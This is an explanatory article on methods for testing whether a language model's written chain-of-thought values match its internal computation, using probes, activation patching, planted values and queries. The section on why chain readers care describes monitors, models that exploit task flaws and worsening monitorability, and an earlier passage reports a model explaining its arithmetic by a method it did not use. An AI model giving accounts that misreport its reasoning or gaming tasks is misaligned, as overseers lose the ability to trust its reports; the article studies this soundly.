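# Testing whether a language model's internal values match its written reasoning

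## Stated, elicited, decoded and used values

A large language model produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text often contains intermediate results, such as the length of a triangle's side or the value of a variable. Experiments are needed to determine whether these results record the model's actual calculation, as readers naturally assume. A model can write "B = 5" while its internal computation uses a different number, or no separate value of B at all.

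Researchers can check a written value by interrupting the reasoning and asking the model for it, trying to decode it from the model's activations, or changing something and seeing whether the later reasoning changes. The results can differ from the text and from one another. Most published experiments test the final answer rather than intermediate values, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

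### How a model generates text

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that Jia and Mu (2026) studied in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, every token has a hidden state of 3,584 numbers at each of 42 layers.

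Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from the hidden states at earlier tokens only. After the final layer, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs one token, adds it to the input, and runs again to get the next.

When a model is partway through its reasoning, it predicts the next token by attending to the hidden states over both the original question and the steps written so far. The states over the question don't change as the chain grows, because later tokens can't affect them. If the model worked something out while processing the question, the result therefore remains available even if it never appears in the written reasoning.

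If a number first appears at layer 20, only the layers above 20 can use it at later tokens. Once the model writes the number as a token, every layer can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which then works as a kind of memory. Short problems don't necessarily require this. The model may be able to do two small additions in a single forward pass, in which case the written steps could contribute little to the answer.

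### The running example

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, built arithmetic problems small enough that a researcher can follow every value. One of them reads:

> A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

A model solves it with this chain (the original chains also copy out "A = 1 + B" along the way):

> B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The final answer is the value of A. The target variable, the quantity a test is about, is B. The question doesn't state B's value but gives enough information to work it out. A model could therefore have that value, 5, in its hidden states before it writes anything, compute it only when it reaches "B =" in the chain, or reach the final answer, 6, without ever computing B.

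| Value of B | How a researcher gets it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Reads the chain of thought | The 5 in "B = 5" |
| Elicited | Stops the model at a chosen cut point and asks for B | The number in the model's reply |
| Decoded | Predicts B from a hidden state | The digit that prediction yields |
| Used | Changes a candidate value and watches what follows | The number on which "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6" depend |

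A mismatch is a disagreement between any two of these values. Timing complicates the comparison. B has no stated value until the text reaches "B = 5", but a researcher can elicit one at any cut point. The decoded value can differ at every token and layer. The used value depends on which later step is being examined, since the line "A = 1 + 5" might depend on the written 5 while the final "A = 6" depends on something else. In forced answering, researchers stop the chain and make the model give its final answer immediately, which tests A but provides little direct evidence about B.

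### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a value from hidden states. To build one for B, they run the model on thousands of problems of the same form, save the hidden state at a fixed token and layer each time, and label it with the correct B. The simplest version, a linear probe, gives each digit *d* a score and picks the highest:

> decoded value = the digit *d* with the largest **w**_d · **h** + b_d

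Here **h** is the hidden state, and the probe learns the weights **w**_d and the offset b_d for digit d. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested each on 2,000 others that shared no sums with them. High accuracy on the new problems is good evidence that the hidden state carries information about B, but it does not show that the model uses that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe can pick up information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Asking the model for B is a different kind of test, called a query, and has its own problems.

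Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to test whether the model uses the information in them. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". A researcher saves a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with that state pasted in at the same layer and the matching position. If the model now writes "Paris", the pasted state was enough to change the answer. If it still writes "Rome", the information that determined the answer was elsewhere.

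For B, the second problem might be "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4; A = ?", where B is 6 and A is 7. The researcher takes the hidden states at the tokens where the model writes "B = 6" and copies them into the original run. A final answer of 7 would mean the answer depends on the information about B in those states, while an unrelated number might mean only that the patch disrupted the model.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied this stricter standard to chains of two to six look-ups among invented names. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, patching the hidden states at an intermediate step changed the final answer to the predicted name 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions. Editing the name in the text did so 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the written steps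 matter. That may be right, but some of the gap between editing and patching could come from the patching method, since even patching the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83% of cases.

### How the values come apart

The best-documented mismatch is between stated and decoded values. When Llama 3.2 3B got problems like the running example wrong, Kudo and colleagues often found that their probes had decoded the correct B before the model wrote a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied word problems that need only addition. In a set of intermediate steps that the model got wrong about half the time, their probes could usually recover the first digit of the true sum. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested the final answer by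 patching hidden states from single tokens of a chain into a run where the model answers directly. This often produced the right answer even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one.

Elicited and decoded values can also differ in this way. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for three-digit sums without any written reasoning, so the reply was also the final answer. The model got half the questions in their data wrong, yet the better probes found the correct first digit more than 90% of the time. Even if all the probes' misses were on the questions the model got wrong, the probes would still have been right on about four in five of those questions. Sun and colleagues think the probes are probably sharpening partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into output, rather than reading a clean copy of the correct sum.

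A stated value can also differ from the one the model then uses. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that gives a triangle's longest side as 16 instead of the correct 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change. In the running example this would look like "B = 6, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". Jia and Mu produced such situations deliberately by altering one step of a correct chain, cutting off everything after it and letting the model continue. On grade-school maths problems, Gemma-2-9B still reached the right final answer about 96% of the time, usually without mentioning the altered step. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it answered wrongly 41% of the time. How often the model was counted as openly correcting the error, rather than passing over it, depends heavily on the instructions given to the AI judge that sorts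 the replies, but the share of wrong answers does not.

A model may not use a value that a probe can decode from its hidden states. Kudo and colleagues' best probe could read B correctly about half the time while Qwen2.5-7B was still processing the question, against 18% for A. But when they replaced the hidden states over "B = 2 + 3" in the question with states from a different problem, the model's "B = 5" in the chain hardly ever changed. Replacing the states over the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in the chain did change it. So this model seems to have redone the addition from the step it had just written, largely without using whatever it had worked out about B earlier. Some other models showed a weak dependence on the question.

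Two made-up cases show how the values in the remaining two pairs can differ. Suppose a researcher stops the chain after "A = 1 + 5" and asks for B, and the model replies 6, perhaps because it finished the sum. The stated value is 5 and the elicited value is 6. Now suppose the researcher instead changes the written step to "B = 7". If asked for B, the model goes back to the question and replies 5, but if allowed to continue, it writes "A = 1 + 7, A = 8". The elicited value is 5 and the used value is 7.

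A real case resembles the last example, though it concerns a method rather than a value. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled looking up the approximate sum of two numbers of that size. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it generated an explanation based on the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

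### Faithfulness and three separate questions

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) borrow a similar definition in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They ran early tests of faithfulness by cutting chains of thought short or planting mistakes in them.

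*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* breaks faithfulness into four conditions. Each step should matter, so that changing a step such as "B = 5" changes what follows. The answer should come from the reasoning, not from something like a hint in the prompt that the chain never mentions. The chain should disclose every factor that was critical to the result, though it need not describe every internal operation. And the steps should be correct by the usual standards of reasoning. But Barez and colleagues grant that a model can reason badly, and a chain that accurately reports bad reasoning is surely faithful to it, so it seems better to treat correctness separately from faithfulness.

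That leaves three questions which are easy to run together:

- Is the written value correct? Anyone who can add 2 and 3 can check this without access to the model.
- Does the model hold that value? Elicited and decoded values bear on this.
- Does the answer depend on it? Only an intervention, such as editing the text or patching hidden states, can settle this.

A "yes" to one of these questions is only weak evidence about the others. The chain "B = 7, A = 1 + 7, A = 8" is wrong but may be entirely faithful, and the correct chain may be unfaithful if the model reached 6 another way.

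Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, distinguish between a written chain being correct and the model's answer depending on it. They trained very small models on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. A correct chain goes from 2 × 9 − 19 to 18 − 19 to 96. If the written 18 is changed to 20, a model that reasons stepwise works from the altered line and answers 1. A "skip-step" model ignores that line, works from the original problem and still answers 96. Both models answer 96 on the unaltered chain, so checking the arithmetic can't tell them apart.

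The models learned to rely on the written step when the training data was clean, and to skip it when enough of the written steps in the data contained errors. These are tiny models trained on a single task, so the result shows what can happen, not how often it happens in large models. It also doesn't show whether a model that skips the written 18 still encodes 18 in its hidden states.

### Why people who read chains care

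Developers increasingly use chains of thought to check a model's behaviour. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors, automated systems that scan a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious so that someone can block the action or look at it more closely. A monitor can be useful even if some chains are incomplete, because models that exploit a flaw in a task have sometimes written plainly that they are doing so. But if the written values are correct and the answer does not depend on them, a chain with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the underlying computation was also free of problems. An engineer who uses the written steps to trace a fault may also fix a step that had no effect on the answer.

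Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. They estimate that about 22% make a central claim that depends on the chain reflecting the model's actual computation. Among the 35 medical papers in the sample, the share was 40%.

Models may also be getting harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on tests of models before their release. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and says the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought for monitorability. It also found that some changes to how developers build and train models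 improve the models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

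## Choosing the variable and the point at which to stop

Before comparing the four values, a researcher has to choose which variable to ask about and where to stop the chain. A bad choice of either can make a model appear to hold a value that it has only copied or guessed.

### What makes a good target variable

The researcher needs to know the variable's correct value to mark a reply right or wrong. The variable should also keep one value throughout the problem. If B were 5 on one line and 8 on the next, a reply of 5 could be a mistake or a correct answer about the earlier line. Kudo and colleagues left out such problems.

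The answer should depend on the variable, which is hard to ensure because a model may reach the answer another way. In "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", a model can add 1 and 2, then add 3, and get 6 without ever computing 5. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, prevented this in tests on small models trained from scratch. The model had to combine two numbers, replace the result with another number from a fixed table, and only then do the final addition. Regrouping the sum doesn't help here because the table look-up comes before the final addition.

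Even when the answer depends on the variable, the model may not need to write the variable down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even frontier models cannot do five-digit ones. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also without written reasoning, correctly answered 60% of questions that required combining two known facts and 34% of those that required three. These results cover only final answers, and newer models can presumably do more, so researchers have to check each model by asking for the final answer with no written reasoning. The running example works better as an illustration than as an actual test, because any current model can add 2 and 3 without writing anything down.

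The value should not appear in the question, because the model could then copy it. Merin found that even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence leaves a detectable trace in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It is easy to break this rule by accident. One of Kudo and colleagues' illustrations adds a third variable, "C = 4 + 5", to the running example, which puts B's value into the question. B's value should also be separable from the final answer. Among problems that begin "A = 1 + B", anyone who knows A knows B, so a probe that seems to read B might be reading A. Merin's solution was to use pairs of problems with the same answer but different intermediate values, such as these:

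> A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?
>
> A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3; A = ?

A is 6 in both problems, but B is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. If a researcher moves only the second problem's B into the first, the model should answer 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either problem.

Finally, the value should be hard to guess. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) re-examined an earlier study in which a probe seemed to decode the contents of seven beakers as a text described liquids being poured between them. In 62.7% of cases the beaker's contents were the same as at the start, and in another 24.9% the beaker was empty, which a word like "drain" can reveal. The probe was right on 86.8% of these easy cases and on 3.1% of the rest.

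Some numerical values are also more common than others. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that on a version of their maths problems with five possible final answers, always guessing 0 was right about 32% of the time. In six of Kudo and colleagues' nine models, the probes' score for reading A before the chain was only 17.8% or 17.9%. The similarity of these scores across models suggests that the probes had learned little except which digit was most common. One remedy is to choose B's value first, with every digit equally likely, and then pick operands that produce it.

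### Four sources of target variables

| Source | Where the correct value comes from | Does the question contain the value? | What it loses in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated arithmetic | The program that writes the problem | Not if the numbers are chosen with care | Rigid format, small numbers |
| Objects moving between boxes | The program that writes the story | Yes, as the name of an object or place | Few objects, simple moves |
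| Program execution | A recording of the program as it runs | Sometimes | Little in the code, more in the questions |
| Two-hop questions | Known facts | No | Contrived wording, no written steps |

Generated arithmetic gives the most control. Kudo and colleagues' five levels of difficulty vary the number of steps, whether a variable appears before its value can be worked out, and whether the problem contains an unnecessary equation. Ye and colleagues used problems closer to ordinary word problems. Their generator draws a network of quantities that depend on one another, describes each in an English sentence, and shuffles the sentences. The harder set has at least 90 trillion solution patterns, and the patterns used for testing never occur in training. The problems are still artificial, though, with sentences about things like the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio and arithmetic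 that wraps around at 23, so that 17 + 13 is 7.

In Kim and Schuster's task, a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. They ask about every box at the start and after every operation, which makes 91 questions per story. Many are trivial because no operation has affected the box, so the model can copy its contents from the opening line. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore reports accuracy separately for each number of operations affecting the box. Even in the hard cases, the correct object is somewhere in the text, so the model has to select a value rather than calculate one as it would in arithmetic.

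Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, object that the box task is closer to executing a program than to reading. They wrote short narratives about people carrying objects around, and asked where an object ended up. Some versions used invented words or out-of-place objects, so that a model couldn't rely on where such things usually go. They also varied which object they asked about, to separate the effect of a complicated story from that of a recent mention. The drawback is that a story has at most four locations, so a random guess among them is right at least a quarter of the time. In these tests, the question also comes at the end of a text that the researchers wrote. To study a chain of thought, a researcher would have to get the model to write out the moves itself.

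Programs are more realistic material, and their answers are equally certain. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran Python programs and recorded the value of every variable. Language models then wrote questions about those values, and human experts checked the questions. The dataset has 255 programs for 60 problems, with several differently written solutions to each problem. This variety matters because models tended to predict a program's final output best when a model from their own family had written the code. Variables in loops keep changing, so a question has to specify the moment. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) asks for a variable's type and value after a particular statement has run, though in a loop the question would also need to give the iteration. The problems in *CoRE* come from public benchmarks, so a model that recognises one may know what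 the program returns without working through it.

A two-hop question joins two facts through an entity that it doesn't name, as in "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The linking entity, John Lennon, is the target variable. A model might still answer "Yoko Ono" by associating her with *Imagine*, without identifying Lennon. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes two prompts for filtering out such shortcuts, and checks that the model can name the performer when asked directly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", which a model can't link from its pretraining data. But models often fail to combine facts they learned separately unless they write out the steps. And if the model answers without writing them out, there is no stated value to compare with the internal one.

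### Where to stop the chain

If a researcher stops the running example before the chain begins and asks for B, a reply of 5 shows that the model can get B from the question, but not that it had worked B out before being asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models in the box task seem to gather the relevant information only once the query names a box. A wrong reply in the running example shows that the model can't report B yet, though a probe might still find some trace of it.

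Once the model has written "B = 2 + 3", it can get B from that line without going back to the question. A correct reply shows that it can do the sum. If the same model often failed before the chain, a correct reply also shows that restating the operands helped. A wrong reply suggests that the addition itself is too hard, or that the query disrupted the calculation. Some test formats have no such line to stop after. Merin also used a short chain, "b = 5, a = 6", which forces the model to take the operands from the question. In that format, swapping the hidden state at the end of b's equation in the question changed the written b in 96% of pairs. With the restated line, the same swap made no difference in a small check of 40. A finding about when a model computes B may therefore hold for only one way of writing the chain.

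Stopping the run just after "B =" helps check the query. The model would write B's value next, so the researcher can let one copy of the run continue and apply the query to another. If the first copy writes 5 and the second gives 6, the query probably caused the error. If both give 5, the model can produce B at this point, but it may not have computed it earlier.

If the text is cut after "B = 5", a correct reply is almost no evidence that the model computed B, because a model that has never done the addition can copy the number from the text. Small models seem especially prone to this. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) found that models with one to three billion parameters largely copied their final answer from whichever number came last before it, even when the steps were out of order. This cut is still useful as a control. A model that gets B wrong here has misunderstood the query or can't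 follow the reply format, and its errors at earlier cuts may have the same cause.

Several steps later, after "A = 1 + 5, A = 6", the model has to pick B's value out of several numbers. A reply of 5 shows that it can still find or recompute that value. A reply of 6 suggests that it has confused B with A or copied the latest number. Neither reply shows whether the model used B to reach A.

The running example needs a small change to test overwriting:

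> B = 2 + 3, B = B + 3, A = 1 + B; A = ?

Here B is first 5 and then 8. If the chain stops after "B = 5 + 3", the old value is in the text and the new one isn't, so a reply of 8 means the model has applied the update. If it stops after "B = 8", the model only has to choose the right line. A reply of 5 is an old-value error at either stopping point, provided the query clearly asks for the current value. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into current values, old values, values of other variables and everything else. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on the paper's simple overwriting task, it returned an old value of the right variable in 331 of 333 cases. Prompts of the same length without overwriting stayed easy, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. *Unable to Forget* (2025) uses a similar design with up to 46 variables, each updated many times. In both tasks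 the prompt states every value and the queried value is the final answer, so the results show how well models select a value but not how well they update values they have calculated themselves.

### Tokens, sentences and paragraphs

The cuts after "B = 2 + 3" and after "B =" are only a few characters apart, so a researcher needs to cut by token to distinguish them. Qwen2.5-7B gives the space before a digit its own token, so the cut after "B =" could come before or after that space. A value of several digits may also take up several tokens, and a cut between them would reveal part of the answer.

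Studies that stop the reasoning early to get the final answer usually cut it into larger pieces. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts at the end of each sentence and also tests the model with no chain at all. It drops problems the model already solved without a chain, so its results apply only to problems where the reasoning helped. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) stops after each reasoning step, closes the model's thinking section and adds the opening words of an answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits at blank lines, then divides long paragraphs at sentences next to words like "Wait" or "Therefore". If this gives more than 30 steps, it tests about 30 evenly spaced cuts.

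Cutting the reasoning at the ends of sentences or paragraphs is reasonable for finding roughly when a model settles on an answer, but it can miss the point just before the model writes an intermediate value. If a sentence reads "B is 2 + 3 = 5," as a typical one might, a cut at its end comes after the 5, so the test measures copying. Paragraph cuts are worse, since the model may have written B's value and used it twice before the first cut.

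### Distractors and planted values

A distractor is a variable that doesn't affect the answer, such as C in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 3; A = ?". If a model questioned before the chain begins is right about C as often as about B, it may be doing each sum only when asked. If it does much better on B, it may have prioritized the value required for the answer, but B could also just be easier. The two sums should therefore be equally hard, and B and C should swap places in half the problems.

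Changing the final question gives a cleaner comparison. Ye and colleagues sometimes generate a problem and then pick a new quantity to ask about, to test their model on unfamiliar problems. The same method can turn a needed variable into a distractor. If the final question becomes "C = ?", B is no longer needed, though its equation is unchanged. Because a model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, any difference in how it treats B has to arise at the question or later.

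Changing a value in the written reasoning, such as replacing "B = 5" with "B = 8", makes the stated value differ from the correct one. If the model then gives B as 5, it has used the question or something it computed earlier. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, replaced one intermediate number at random and worked out in advance what should follow. In one multiplication, changing a carried digit from 2 to 4 should turn 59451 into 59471, and their model wrote 59471. When one operand was 0 or 1, however, the model often took a shortcut and ignored the altered digit, so test problems should avoid multiplying by 0 or 1.

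*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) instead prompts a language model to act as an "evil mathematician" and write a plausible but wrong next step. This step looks more like a real mistake, but there may be no single number that should follow from it. The plain numerical change is better for testing a particular value.

### A test plan for one problem

The following plan uses the problem with the distractor:

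> A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 3; A = ?

The target variable B is 5, the distractor C is 7 and the final answer A is 6. If the researcher replaces B's value with 8, A should become 9. The question contains only the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the researcher can usually tell where a wrong answer came from.

| Chain before the cut | What to ask for | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B and, in a separate run, C | Similar accuracy if the model does sums on request; higher for B if it gives priority to what it needs |
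| "B = 2 + 3" | B and, in a separate run, C | If restating the operands helps, accuracy rises for B and not for C |
| "B =" | B; in a second run, let the model continue | 5 in both; a difference points to the query |
| "B = 5" | B | 5 almost always; errors show how often the query fails |
| "B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6" | B | 5 if the model finds the right number; 6 if it copies the latest |
| "B = 8" (planted) | B; in a second run, let the model continue to A | B: 8 if it follows the text, 5 if it doesn't. A: 9 if the answer depends on the written value, 6 if it doesn't |

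The overwriting problem needs separate runs that stop after "B = 5 + 3" and after "B = 8". At both points, B's current value is 8 and its old value is 5, while a reading of 9 would suggest that the model has skipped ahead to A.

A real test would keep this layout but use hundreds of sums that the model often gets wrong without a chain of thought. After a planted change, only the lines that ought to change should count towards the score, because otherwise predictions that ignore the change can still score well. In *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026), models predict how software will respond after someone edits its code or stored data. Ignoring the edit gives the right response 75.7% of the time overall, but never when the edit alters the response.

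## Asking for the value: wording, answer formats and scoring

After choosing B and the cut points, a researcher still has to decide how to ask for B's value. The query doesn't change the model's hidden states up to the cut, but one wording might get the reply 5 and another the reply 3. The answer format and the scoring rule can also change the result.

### The query procedure

The basic method goes back to Lanham and colleagues, who used it on the final answer. They collected complete chains first, then gave each one back to the model cut down to no sentences, one sentence, two sentences and so on, and asked for the answer each time. To elicit B instead, a researcher would:

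1. Give the model the problem, let it write its whole chain, and save every token.
2. Return to the first cut point and remove everything after it.
3. Append a query that asks for B.
4. Record the reply and, where possible, the probability of each candidate value.
5. Discard the query and the reply, and restore the original chain.
6. Repeat at the next cut point.

If the researcher skipped step 5, a reply of "5" would stay in the text, and the model could copy it at every later cut. Discarding the branch takes little extra compute, because the software can store the hidden states for the chain once and reuse them for every query.

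The chain has to be saved because a model that picks its words partly at random may state a different B on a second attempt. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated chains from DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). For the replies, they set the temperature to 0, so that the model always wrote its most likely token, and limited each reply to one token. A change in the reply between two cuts then comes from the added reasoning, not from chance. Their queries asked for the final answer, but the same settings would suit queries about B.

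The one-token limit also stops the model from reasoning further before it replies. In contrast, *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) stops the chain after a fraction X of its tokens, inserts an interruption, and lets the model write the rest of its reasoning before the final answer. The score is the probability that this answer is correct at each X. This method suits studies of users who want an early answer or add information midway, but for B it would mix up what the model could report at the cut with what it worked out afterwards. Even a one-token reply comes after a forward pass over the query, so short queries are preferable.

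### Three prompts for the running example

Suppose the researcher cuts the chain after "B = 2 + 3". In the examples below, the added words are in bold. The simplest query continues the text:

> A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?
>
> B = 2 + 3, **B =**

This disturbs the chain very little, because the model would probably have written it next anyway. But it only works at some cuts. If the researcher adds "B =" before the chain begins, the model is likely to write "2 + 3", because its chains restate the sum before solving it. A program that reads only the first digit would record B as 2. After "A = 1 + 5", the chain is already past B, so a sudden "B =" would be out of place.

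Models trained to reason before answering usually mark where the reasoning ends, and the researcher can insert that marker early and add the opening words of an answer:

> A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?
>
> B = 2 + 3, [marker that ends the reasoning] **The value of B is**

Most studies that force a final answer supply a prefix for the model to complete. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses `{"answer": "` for multiple-choice questions, which starts a data format in which the next token has to be the answer. For numbers it uses `\boxed{`, which models commonly put around the result of a maths problem. Neither prefix would work for an intermediate value B, since the model would naturally fill in the value of A, the final answer. A prefix for an intermediate value has to name the variable, as in `{"B": "`.

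Boppana and colleagues chose the prefixes that most often led to an immediate reply with one of the four answer letters. This is sensible, but it only ensures usable replies, since a wording could get a digit every time and still favour the wrong digit.

Finally, the researcher can put a separate question in a new turn of the conversation:

> **What is the value of B at this point in your working? Reply with one digit.**

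The question can be as precise as necessary, which helps with variables that change. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied language models that control an agent in a simulated household. They added separate questions, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", to the record of what the agent had done and observed. With a reasoning model, researchers should check whether the chat template, which turns a conversation into the model's actual input, keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. Some templates delete it, and the model would then answer without the partial chain. Researchers should also check whether the model starts reasoning again in the new turn, which it may do unless they supply an empty reasoning section.

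For small sums, closing the reasoning and naming the variable is probably the best default, because it works at every cut. The researcher should still repeat the test with a few paraphrases, such as "B equals" and "The number B stands for is", and report the results for each. The researcher should choose the wordings using separate problems, to avoid the temptation to keep whichever one gives the most interesting mismatch.

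### Answer formats

| Format | Example | What it measures | Typical bias | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "The value of B is" | The value the model produces without seeing any options | Copying a nearby number, or giving a common one | Paraphrased queries, every digit equally frequent |
| Multiple choice | "B is: W) 3, X) 5, Y) 6, Z) 8" | Which of the offered values the model prefers | Favouring one letter or position | Shuffled options |
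| Yes or no | "Is B equal to 5?" | Whether the model accepts a proposed value | Favouring "yes" or "no" | Equal numbers of true and false proposals |
| Number with confidence | "Give B and how sure you are, from 0 to 100%" | The value, and what the model writes about its certainty | High, round percentages | Comparison with actual accuracy, paraphrased queries |
| "Not yet determined" allowed | "Give B, or reply 'not yet determined'" | The value, and how ready the model is to commit to one | Depends on how strongly the wording urges caution | Paraphrased queries, problems where the right reply is known |

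The answer format will often depend on the type of variable. Gao and colleagues wrote questions about several aspects of a program's behaviour, including the results of arithmetic, which suit a numeric answer, and whether a compound condition holds, which suits a yes or no.

Free-text answers need a rule for when two replies count as the same. "5", "five" and "B is 5" should all count as 5, and for the two-hop question about *Imagine*, "Lennon" should match "John Lennon". *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* includes a task where the answer is a search query, and counts two queries as equal if their vector representations have a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of at least 0.9. This kind of rule would be risky for numbers, because "B is 5" and "B is 6" are nearly the same sentence and could be counted as equal.

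Multiple choice avoids that problem, but it shows the model the correct value. A model that can't produce 5 might still recognise it, so multiple-choice scores aren't comparable with free-text ones. The labels in the table run from W to Z because "A" and "B" are variable names. Wrong options are most useful when they correspond to likely errors. Here 3 is the last number before the cut and 6 is the final answer, while 8 doesn't correspond to any particular error. To cancel out any preference for a letter, the researcher can rotate the options so that each value appears once under each label, then average each value's probability over the four versions.

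For yes-or-no questions, Wang and colleagues remove the bias by subtraction. Just before a model picks a token, it gives every token a raw score, called a logit. They take the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", then subtract the same difference for the question on its own, without the preceding text:

> corrected score = (yes − no, with the text) − (yes − no, without the text)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference for "Is B equal to 5?" is 1.2 after the partial chain, so the model would answer "yes". If the difference is 2.0 without the problem or chain, the corrected score is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, which means the text pushed the model towards "no". Wang and colleagues then multiply the score by −1 whenever the true answer is "no", so a positive score means the text pushed the model towards the true answer.

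They applied this to 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored something the agent had just observed, such as a knife on a table. The average score was near zero before the agent acted, clearly on the wrong side after it acted but before it saw the result, and still on the wrong side after it saw the result. The ignored observations are intermediate facts about the state of a task, so this is one of the closest published cases to asking for B. But the relevant fact was already written in the text, whereas a model has to calculate B.

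The subtraction is only a partial remedy because "Is B equal to 5?" is a strange question without a problem, and a model's preference when answering it may differ from its preference in a normal prompt. The researcher should therefore propose false values as often as true ones. A model that accepts 5 may also accept 6, which the researcher can detect by asking about all ten digits and comparing the scores.

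When a query asks for a value and a confidence level, the value should come first, because otherwise the model has to rate a value it hasn't written. But once a value such as "5" is in the text, the model may give a high rating to whatever number is there. The researcher can check for this by replacing the 5 with a 6 and seeing whether the stated confidence falls. Comparing the stated confidence with the probability the model gave to the token "5" is also useful, since the two can differ.

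All these formats push the model to give a value even if it has none. Boppana and colleagues allowed an "N/A" reply in a related task, where a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read part of a chain of thought and predicted which option the first model would choose. To discourage the second model from working out the answer itself, they told it not to solve the question and to return "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

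A query for B can include an answer option for a value the model hasn't worked out yet, but the option needs careful wording. "Not yet determined" is ambiguous, because the equation "B = 2 + 3" determines B before anyone has done the sum. "Not yet worked out in the steps so far" is clearer, though it refers to the text more than to the model's internal state. Two controls test whether the model uses the option properly. The model should never choose it when the chain of thought already contains "B = 5", and should always choose it when the researcher has deleted B's equation from the problem.

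### From replies to scores

If token probabilities are available, the researcher can compare the candidate values directly. For the ten digits, the normalised probability of a value *v* is:

> p(v) = P(v) / [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(9)]

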